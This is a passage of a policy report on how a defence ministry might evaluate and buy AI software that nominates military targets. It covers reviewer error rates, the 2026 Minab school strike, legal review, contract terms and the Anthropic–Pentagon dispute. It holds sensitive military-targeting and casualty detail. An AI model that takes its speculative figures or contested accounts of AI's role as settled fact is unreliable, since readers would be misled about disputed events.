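Better review can prevent many errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, the better version of the software nominated 95 false targets. Reviewers who catch 80% of them let 19 through, while reviewers who catch 30% let about 67 through. If each strike on a false target kills three civilians, 57 civilians die in the first case and about 200 in the second.

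Poor review can also undo much of the benefit of better software. Reviewers who caught 80% of the worse version's 475 false targets let 95 through. The better version produces one-fifth as many false targets, but if the ministry buys it and its reviewers then relax and catch only 30%, about 67 still get through, a drop of less than a third.

These catch rates are illustrative, but people do seem to relax in this way. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A ministry can't assume that human reviewers will check the software's output as well as they did when the software was worse.

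### Reasons not to strike a lawful target

Reviewers may also notice reasons to refuse a strike even when the target is genuine. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) cite "naked soldier" cases, in which an enemy soldier is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The soldier is a lawful target, but someone about to shoot may hesitate, and philosophers disagree about whether the killing would be permissible.

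Wood and Rebera argue that nobody can train a targeting system on every factor that might count against using lethal force. People can notice that something matters without looking for it, and they can't always turn this ability into rules. For example, a reviewer in a headquarters might notice that an enemy unit is packing up to go home a few hours before a ceasefire.

An obvious objection to human review is that tired people miss things. The crew of the Vincennes had more relevant data than most reviewers will have, but their judgement under stress made the outcome worse. A defender of automation could add that software examines the thousandth file as carefully as the first.

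Wood and Rebera accept much of this. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue, overload and emotional stress use up, and they say a nap is sometimes the right operational decision. They advise avoiding opaque systems by default and delegating tasks to them only when a commander would otherwise run out of judgement. They add that a commander who has delegated tasks should end the day with almost no judgement left, because otherwise the delegation was unnecessary.

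That last standard seems dangerous for target reviewers, who still need good judgement when they review the last nomination of a shift. Delegating more tasks to software may not solve the problem either. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* points out that systems that reduce mental load can also encourage people to leave too much of the judgement to machines.

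Human judgement is probably worth keeping, but only if reviewers can use it. A reviewer with six minutes and a one-line summary won't notice that a unit is packing up. A ministry that relies on reviewers' judgement should show them the scene, allow them to refuse lawful targets, and record their reasons. If they approve thousands of nominations without refusing a single lawful target, they probably aren't exercising that judgement.

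### Comparing the remedies

Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that having the software explain its nominations can increase misplaced trust if the explanations are too simple or take too much effort to follow. The same research found that the most effective designs get users to think critically about the software's output and verify it independently.

A second-source check requires a reviewer to find evidence that the software did not use. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 60% of 95 false nominations. If they use different evidence and make independent mistakes, they both miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), or about 15. If the second reviewer reads the same summary and makes the same mistakes, they both miss 38. A second signature therefore adds little unless the second reviewer has a separate source of evidence.

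In the earlier staffing example, giving every nomination two 30-minute reviews would take 1,000 hours a day. A ministry might require them only for named individuals and for buildings that civilians may use. For a moving launcher, a second source may not be available in time.

A less demanding option is to show reviewers the evidence before the software's advice. The reviewer looks at the images and records without the software's label or score, writes down a judgement, and only then sees the software's conclusion. The West Point experiment used roughly this order. But reviewers who see only objects the software has nominated as targets already know its conclusion. The headquarters would therefore have to mix in other objects, which would double the workload if they made up half the files. Reviewers may also cling to a wrong first answer, so a third person should settle disagreements.

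Planted errors, already used in the trials, can also show whether these measures are working in daily service. The headquarters counts how many the reviewers reject. With 20 planted errors a day, it would have 100 after five days. If reviewers caught 80 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between about 72% and 88%. Judging one reviewer takes much longer because, when 50 reviewers share 1,000 nominations, each sees only about two planted errors every five working days.

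The planted cases have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them. Nominations that earlier reviewers rejected would be a good source. The headquarters also needs a technical block that stops any planted case that a reviewer approves from reaching a weapon. Some planted cases should contain real targets that staff have already confirmed, because otherwise reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

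Planted errors measure reviewers' attention fairly well, but they can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares. If headquarters believes an old record is correct, it won't plant that record as an error, and only a separate source is likely to expose the mistake.

Limits on tempo, such as the cap on nominations in option C, protect the time reviewers need for the other remedies to work. A cap has a military drawback, because some real targets will escape while their nominations wait for review. Without one, a commander can formally adopt all the other remedies and still send the same ten people 1,000 nominations.

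A ministry should therefore set the cap first and add second-source checks for the targets most likely to involve civilians. It can use planted errors to adjust the cap. If reviewers catch fewer than an agreed share of these errors, the commander has to send them fewer nominations or bring in more reviewers. The ministry should also keep the number of approvals out of reviewers' performance reports, since a reviewer who needs many approvals has a reason not to look closely.

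## How the process failed in the strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military inquiry attributed the strike to an American targeting mistake. The school had once been part of the naval base next door, which US forces were attacking. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, so most of what is known about the targeting comes from anonymous officials and satellite images.

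### How a school stayed on the target list

The base belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the future school inside the same compound. By early 2016 it had a wall around it and its own entrances, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post investigation republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. A play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school had also been online for years, Reuters found in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, published in The Business Standard.

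At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In the Associated Press (AP) reconstruction published by The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, a US official says the people developing targets never learned that the building was a school. Others reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the record, which was based on seven-year-old images.

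The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its data by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs it and is years late in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Every target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the responsible agency for Minab was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff.

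It is also unclear what the military thought the building was. One of the Post's sources said the target list identified it as a factory. Another knew that an arms depot in the same area was on the list, but did not know whether officials had mistaken the school for it. Planners added hundreds of sites in the weeks before the war, though the school may not have been among them, since the United States had been preparing target lists for Iran for decades.

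CNN reported in July that the software used to develop targets contained repeated alerts to re-verify outdated information, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war, CNN's sources said in a later report by Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Officers at Central Command then worked out the coordinates from outdated DIA data.

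Two further checks might have caught the mistake. The first, vetting, is optional under US doctrine. It is unclear whether Central Command ordered it, although a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The second is a late review. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers normally look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has said publicly whether reviewers asked for that comparison, or who approved the target, though a three-star commander usually gives approval after a legal review.

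### The strike and the casualty counts

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. Teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that all schools were closing. Many pupils were still waiting for their parents when the school was hit. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but a later time seems more likely. An injured teacher recalled the first missile at about 11:16, and a father told the Post that he had reached the school at about 11:20, before the explosions.

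Airwars (2026) counted at least two missile strikes on the school and the pharmacy beside it, while an Iranian education official counted three. Munitions experts identified a Tomahawk cruise missile in a video of a strike on a nearby building. Of the United States, Israel and Iran, only the United States has Tomahawks.

| Who counted | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, on the day | At least 108 | They expected the number to rise |
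| Iranian state media | 168 | Some reports give 168 children plus 14 adults, and the Post gives at least 175 people |
| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus |
| Airwars, updated in October | 157 to 168 | Names for 157 people, including 123 children |

The Airwars minimum is the most reliable figure, because its researchers identified each person by name and looked for sources independent of the government. The figure of 168 dead children is probably the total death toll, misreported as the number of children, since the prosecutor later counted 120 pupils among the dead. Airwars also recorded at least 95 people injured.

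### What is known about the part AI played

The Post reported that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One (2026) explains that Anthropic's model Claude was one part of Maven, so describing it as a chatbot choosing targets alone is misleading. No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude proposed the school. Amnesty International USA notes that Anthropic's chief executive did not know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets in Iran.

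Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed human analysts who had missed the school or failed to enter it in the target database. Albergotti writes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can compare far more images than people can, and that even an internet search might have found the school. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* also calls an old-fashioned database error much more likely, but says Maven and Claude may have made the rush to a thousand targets possible.

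AI has a larger role in Bloomberg's September account of the unreleased inquiry. According to Chennamkulath's (2026) summary of that account in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, officials familiar with the findings described a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

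These accounts are mostly compatible. People left an error in the record years before the war, and AI may then have helped the record pass through the process quickly with little scrutiny. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on AI's role, because Albergotti wrote less than three weeks after the strike, before the investigators had submitted their findings. But "heavy reliance" could mean many things. Maven might have moved the school up the list, or only displayed a target that planners had chosen years earlier.

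The data was almost certainly out of date, and Maven likely handled the target at some stage. It is unknown whether the school would have been hit without Maven. Albergotti may be right that AI could have spotted the change, but the force already had such software and still hit the school.

### What the United States has acknowledged

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closest to doing so publicly when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack on the IRGC base.

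President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, then said he was unsure and promised to accept the inquiry's result, according to an AP report carried by KTNV. In early summer he said "I don't think it was us", and in July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

The formal inquiry began in March under an officer from outside Central Command and was to include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who fired, according to NPR via Michigan Public (2026). The officer submitted findings in April, and Central Command kept them. Lawmakers were demanding their release by July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian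 Kids* (2026). After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, by contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained the operation in less than a month.

Cohen's sources say that DIA analysts almost always review all the relevant intelligence after a notable strike, as the third stage of the damage assessment. They say that by early July nobody had ordered that review for Minab, and Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry's interviews had revealed. A US official replied that the independent inquiry replaced the third stage and that it took time to examine failures going back years. That may explain the delay in publishing, but it is a poor reason to keep the lessons from officers who were still choosing targets in Iran.

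### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 133 actions for its commands and services. The plan included "red teams" to challenge target identifications and a database of civilian-harm incidents. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026). Officials then proposed drastic cuts, on which Defense Secretary Hegseth announced no decision. Commands began shedding staff anyway, and the Army stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors.

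The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advised commands on protecting civilians, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). A letter published by the Office of Senator Luján (2026) says the Pentagon also took civilian-harm specialists off target-development teams. Central Command's own team fell from ten people to one. Its leaders had pressed to keep the full team, ProPublica reported in Defense One (2026).

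When Senator Mark Kelly raised the fall in civilian protection staff from ten to one at a hearing, Cooper did not dispute it. According to the transcript in *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, published by Kelly's office, Cooper replied that the other nine had moved to related work and that "dozens, if not hundreds" of people took part in protecting civilians. When asked whether a targeting error would lead to the nine returning, he called the question hypothetical.

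Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that current and former officials believe the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. A link between the cuts and the Minab strike is plausible but unproven. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the protection centre, told AP that the cuts had stopped its work on updating no-strike lists, which staff already knew were out of date. An updated list might have included the school. But the record had been wrong since about 2016, so the cuts did not cause the error, and the centre had not caught it in the two years before them. The cuts did remove some of the people whose job was to look for such errors.

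### Central Command's changes to Maven

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

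The changes come close to option B, in which software checks for evidence against a target, but Maven still suggests targets as well. They address a weakness, because a program that had checked the building against public maps and recent images would have had a good chance of flagging the target as doubtful.

Yet commanders had reportedly bypassed warnings before the strike, and they could bypass a better warning just as easily. The new rules for refreshing targets may therefore matter more than the new software, if commanders can't waive them. Maven also can't correct the official database, MIDB, so even after an analyst resolves a doubt in Maven, the next planner may still find the old entry in MIDB.

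### What checks before purchase could have exposed

A ministry buying a similar system probably has old records and unconnected databases of its own, and it can look for them before it signs a contract.

An audit of data age would have found the old record of the Minab building if the auditors had asked for the right date. People had reviewed the building several times, so the date of the last review could have looked recent even though the images were seven years old. The audit should therefore use the date of the newest image or report that someone examined.

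Auditors should also compare a random sample of records with the sites as they are now. If six buildings in a sample of 300 have changed from military to civilian use, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about 20 such buildings, and plausibly between 7 and 43. The US commanders already had warnings that their data was old, but an estimate of how many civilian buildings were on the list would have been harder to dismiss.

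The ministry can test whether analysts' corrections reach the target folder without using any AI. Staff enter a made-up correction in each tool that analysts use and time how long it takes to arrive. In the American system, the analyst's 2019 note had still not arrived after almost seven years. If a correction gets lost, the ministry should connect the databases before it adds software that draws targets from them.

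To test whether the system notices that a site has changed use, testers can find 100 buildings that have passed from military to civilian use and give the system the old record and current images of each. They might require it to question at least 95 of the old records. Some of the buildings should stand next to a working base, as the school did, because the surroundings could mislead both software and people. This would also test Albergotti's claim that AI is unlikely to make such a mistake.

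The test also needs to include unchanged buildings. If the system wrongly flags 30% of them, a list of 1,000 real targets would produce 300 false alarms. Analysts would spend 150 hours checking them, at half an hour each, and commanders would soon start to ignore the warnings.

**The bypassed warnings.** A mandatory vetting rule is the check most likely to have saved the school, because it would have worked even with an outdated database. Under such a rule, the software would hold back any target with old intelligence until a named analyst had confirmed it from a recent source. The ministry can test the rule in an exercise by giving a commander an urgent deadline and a target list full of expired records, then seeing whether anyone can click past the block. A pass would be weaker evidence than a failure, since commanders behave more carefully when they know testers are watching.

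The usual objection to vetting, that it takes too long, seems weak for fixed sites in a war planned in advance. The two militaries chose when the war began and, by the Israeli army's account, had already spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets. At half an hour per target, the 50 analysts in the earlier staffing example could have checked the first day's 1,000 or so targets in one shift. Some targets would have needed far longer, and fresh images may have been scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

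Limiting the pace of targeting would probably have done less on its own. A reviewer with an extra half-hour but the same outdated record and images would still have seen a naval base. A limit helps mainly by removing the reason to skip vetting.

Testing the software would not have revealed that the people who updated the no-strike list were gone. Before buying, the ministry should ask who does this work and how many records they check each month. If a supplier offers to automate part of it, the ministry should scrutinize that function as closely as any other. The Intercept reports that an AI assistant cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise, but this does not show whether the assessments were right.

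### The unknown error rate

The strike on Minab can't show whether AI makes this kind of mistake more or less common. Answering that would require comparing the share of false targets in strikes planned with AI to the share in similar strikes planned without it, and neither figure is public. Armed forces made such mistakes before they had AI. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old.

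The official count for Iran is almost no help in estimating how often targeting goes wrong. Cooper said in May that Central Command had one active civilian-casualty investigation after using 13,629 munitions. Those figures give a rate of investigations, not errors, and Cooper also said the command had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in the war, but outsiders usually can't tell whether a particular death came from a wrongly identified target, an accepted risk to people near a real target, or a missile that missed.

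The error in Minab became known because so many children died in one place. If the same outdated record had led to a strike on an empty warehouse, damage assessors might have counted it as a success. To measure the error rate, a force would have to pick struck targets at random, including those that nobody has complained about, and find out what each one was.

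## Legal review and contract terms before purchase

A ministry has the most influence over a targeting system before it signs the contract, because a supplier who wants the sale has a reason to accept conditions from the ministry's lawyers. International law is of limited help in setting those conditions, since most rules about acquiring military technology concern weapons, and software that recommends targets may not count as a weapon. National policy covers some of what international law leaves out, and the contract has to cover much of the rest.

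### What an Article 36 review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. This includes a state that buys a finished product, even if the seller's government has already reviewed it.

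The reviewing lawyer usually starts by checking whether a treaty bans the item outright, as one bans blinding lasers. If none does, the lawyer asks whether the item would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering or be impossible to aim at a specific military objective. Finally, the lawyer asks whether the force could use it as planned and still meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

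Legal review of a rifle bullet relies mostly on evidence about wounds, but a lawyer reviewing targeting software would need to know what share of the targets it nominates are wrong, in which conditions that share rises, and how long a reviewer has to check each nomination. The planned use matters as much as the code. For example, it could be lawful to use a program's scores of people to decide whom analysts should investigate, but unlawful to treat a high score as sufficient grounds for an attack.

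Passing the review proves less than a supplier may suggest, because almost any decision-support system has some lawful use and very few would fail outright. The valuable part is the list of conditions the lawyer attaches, such as a ban on nominating named individuals. Like a test result, the legal finding applies only to the version and use the lawyer examined, so a major retraining or a new function should reopen the review.

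### Whether advice is a "means or method of warfare"

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only advises.

On the narrow reading, a weapon is something that injures or damages, and "means of warfare" also covers the systems and platforms that forces use to attack, such as a launcher or an aircraft. Like a map or a radio, a program that produces a list of targets harms nobody until a person acts on it, and states do not submit maps for weapons review. A "method" is a way of fighting, such as a siege, and a state does not adopt one just by buying software.

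Supporters of the broad reading of Article 36 argue that if "means" covered only things that injure, it would add very little to "weapon", which is already in the sentence. They also point to the article's purpose, which is to stop a state from fielding something that will lead it to break the law. The missile in a strike may have passed its review decades ago, while the software that chose the building is new and has far more influence on whether the attack hits civilians. A force that starts relying on machine-generated target nominations has arguably also adopted a new method of warfare. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska is among those who have argued for reviewing decision-support systems under Article 36.

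The broad reading seems much more persuasive for software that nominates targets than for a program that schedules fuel deliveries. The narrow reading has the awkward result that the same image recogniser would need a review inside a missile but not on a headquarters server. The text does not settle which reading is correct, and a ministry can't assume that its allies read it the same way.

Countries also define weapons differently. An Australian defence instruction from 2005 counts "targeting devices" as weapons, while an American definition from the same period covers only components that directly injure or damage. Only a minority of the Protocol's parties are known to have a formal review procedure, and those states rarely publish the results, so it is hard to tell how many have reviewed a system like Maven.

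A state can review software that nominates targets without deciding what Additional Protocol I requires. The United States never joined the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s as a matter of policy. In 2011 the US Air Force extended legal review to cyber capabilities, even though it was also disputed whether they were weapons. A ministry could do the same for any software that nominates targets. The review would cost very little compared with the system, and the lawyers would see the trial results before the purchase instead of after a strike has gone wrong.

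### What the US directive covers

The best-known national rules on autonomy in weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. (The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part both times.) Before fielding, these officials have to verify that:

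- tests under realistic conditions included what an enemy might do to defeat the system
- trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions off
- someone is monitoring changes in the data, the surroundings and the way people use the system
- engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it does something unintended
- lawyers have completed their review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

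Nearly all of these checks would suit Maven, but the directive does not apply to it. The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and that exclusion covers software that sends a list of targets to an officer.

The directive's scope can be quite arbitrary. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that alert operators to potential targets or prioritize selected targets, as long as the operator still makes the decision. The directive would therefore apply to a recognition program built into a launcher's controls, but not to the same program if it ran at headquarters and sent the same recommendation to the same crew by message. Even when the directive applies, a purely semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review, though it still needs testing, operator training and a legal review.

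One reason to exclude decision support is that a rule on weapons needs a limit, or it would cover even payroll software. Another is that a human is supposed to catch the system's errors, but this depends on the quality of human review, which events in Gaza and Minab give reason to doubt.

A ministry elsewhere can copy the fielding checks and apply them to software that nominates targets. It should also copy the rule on modifications, which requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. The ministry would have to define "substantially" for software that changes every few months. It could, for example, treat any update that fails the retest on an important group of cases as a substantial change.

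### NSPM-11 and the defence bill

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), the memorandum's stated aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial or open-source AI. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the revision, so a ministry that wants to copy the directive's 2023 text should first check that it is still in force.

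Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week after the memorandum and asked for answers by 26 June. The first of six questions was how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including from "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". Gallego also asked:

- whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries would use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to bases and airspace
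- how it was balancing rapid adoption against manipulation by foreign adversaries designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm
- what safeguards protected civilians in countries that host US forces
- whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often
- which civilian-harm staff were working on these weapons and on decision support.

Two of the questions therefore also cover software that the 2023 directive leaves out. Governments that host American forces could usefully ask most of the questions too, and could also ask whether those forces use AI at bases on their territory to nominate targets.

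The president can have a directive rewritten in 90 days, but changing a statute takes another vote in Congress. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported on one attempt to legislate, in the Senate's version of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill text that negotiators had agreed on, based on the committee's version and the House's.

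The research part of the negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes several provisions on AI and testing. Section 217 covers a test and evaluation repository and regional test hubs, and section 218 covers an alternative test pathway for some acquisition programmes. Section 234 sets up a pilot programme on automated tools for protecting AI systems' data. The shared test facilities could help with the shortage of testing capacity, but none of the three sections limits what targeting software may do.

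The headings in the procurement and research parts of the bill do not include the House committee's proposals on AI incident reporting and rapid deployment. Their absence there is not evidence that negotiators dropped them, because Congress often puts AI policy in later parts of these acts, as it did last year with section 1533 on assessing AI models.

### British policy and the Political Declaration

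In November 2024, the British Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), its internal directive on "dependable" AI. The directive covers AI throughout defence, so it applies to a system that nominates targets whether or not anyone calls the system a weapon. Project teams must assess ethical risks over the system's whole life, and the parts of the ministry that use AI must name a senior officer responsible for it. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

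For a buyer of decision support, the British policy is a better model than Directive 3000.09 because suppliers can't escape its rules by repackaging the product. The American directive is more exact about what officials must verify before fielding. A ministry could combine the British scope with the American list of checks. A government can rewrite or waive either policy, and neither gives a civilian harmed by a strike a right to sue.

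The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. However, the more than 50 states that have endorsed it agree to take steps such as legal reviews to keep their military AI within international law. That commitment covers "military AI capabilities" in general, so it applies whether or not a system counts as a means of warfare. The declaration also calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses, for tests throughout a system's life, and for training that reduces automation bias.

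A ministry whose government has endorsed the declaration can therefore cite it when suppliers or its own procurement staff argue that software needs no legal review. However, the declaration sets no minimum standard for passing, and no outside body checks whether states follow it.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts certain weapons. The CCW's latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the 128 member states decide by consensus, and that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted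 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the last night. At about 2 a.m., the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., after reported Russian objections, that phrase and the word "negotiate" were gone.

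Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" because consensus had ruled out anything stronger. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Either way, a ministry buying software in the next two years will have no new treaty rule to follow.

If the talks on autonomous weapons produce a treaty, its rules could still leave out a decision support system that requires a human signature, even if the person who signs has only a few seconds for each target. Buyers of decision support should expect to rely on the existing law of armed conflict, their own national policy and whatever terms they can put in a contract.

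### Terms to settle before signing

Ministries often buy through an integrator, a company that combines other companies' products into one system. In the United States, Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon through partner platforms, and those partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. A ministry can therefore depend on terms it never negotiated. It should make the integrator disclose every component supplier's terms before the sale and secure the rights below from each supplier.

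**Access for testers.** The ministry's testers need access to the exact version that officers will use, including its standing instructions and database connections, and permission to attack it. Some commercial software licences forbid customers to publish test results. A ministry should remove any such clause, or at least keep the right to share results with allies and its parliament. A supplier can fairly ask testers to protect its trade secrets.

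**Notice of model changes.** A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can replace it overnight. The contract should require the ministry's consent to any change, including changes by a component supplier and changes to the model's hidden instructions. If the ministry needs two weeks to repeat its trial with officers, 30 days' notice is a reasonable minimum. Urgent security fixes need faster approval and a shorter test. The ministry also needs the right to keep the old version until the new one passes, perhaps for up to a year, since no supplier will want to maintain it forever.

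**Logs.** For each nomination, the system should record:

- the software version and the score
- the records it used and their dates
- any warnings it gave
- what the reviewer saw, and for how long
- the decision and the reasons for it.

The ministry should hold these logs itself, in a format it can read without the supplier's software. Otherwise, when the contract ends, it could lose the means to investigate a strike. After the Minab strike, for example, such logs could have shown who bypassed the reported warnings about old data. The logs would also be useful to an enemy, so they need the same protection as the target data.

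**Data rights.** Suppliers may want to own the labels and corrections that the ministry's staff add, and the improved model that results, though ownership of the raw intelligence is rarely in dispute. A ministry that gives these away may be paying to improve a product that the supplier then sells to other armies, and it will have to start again if it changes supplier. It should own its staff's corrections and rejected nominations, be able to export them, and forbid the supplier to train other customers' models on them without permission. The supplier may charge more for these terms.

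**Ending the contract.** Suppose a replacement takes 60 days to install and another 90 to test. If either side can end the contract with 30 days' notice, the headquarters could be without tested software for 120 days. The contract should require the supplier to continue the service for at least 150 days after notice, unless the ministry chooses to stop sooner. The ministry should also have its staff work without the system for a few days every year, so that they still know how to do the job if the contract ends.

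A large buyer can insist on most of these terms, but a small one may be offered only a standard contract. The small buyer could negotiate jointly with allies. If that fails, it should limit how it uses the system according to which terms are missing. For example, if the contract does not require the vendor to give notice of changes, the buyer might use the software for searching images but not for nominating targets, because it could not tell whether the current version was the one that passed the trials.

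### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) shows what can happen when a buyer and a supplier disagree about limits on a product after the buyer has come to depend on it. Much of their correspondence became public through lawsuits. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

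American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones, allowing foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Neither limit would clearly stop a headquarters from using Claude to rank targets for human approval.

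In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two.

Anthropic gives two kinds of reason for its proposed limits in its documents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, that training and testing had not shown Claude to be safe for either use. Amodei wrote on 15 January that the limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Amodei repeatedly offered to help move Claude off the Pentagon's systems if the department preferred another supplier.

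The Pentagon's documents are mostly about who decides how the military uses AI. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the wording. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

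Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access requested. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote that the commander-in-chief decides how the military fights. The war with Iran began the following day.

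Hegseth made the formal risk determination on 3 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The dispute therefore went to two courts, which reached very different conclusions.

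| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
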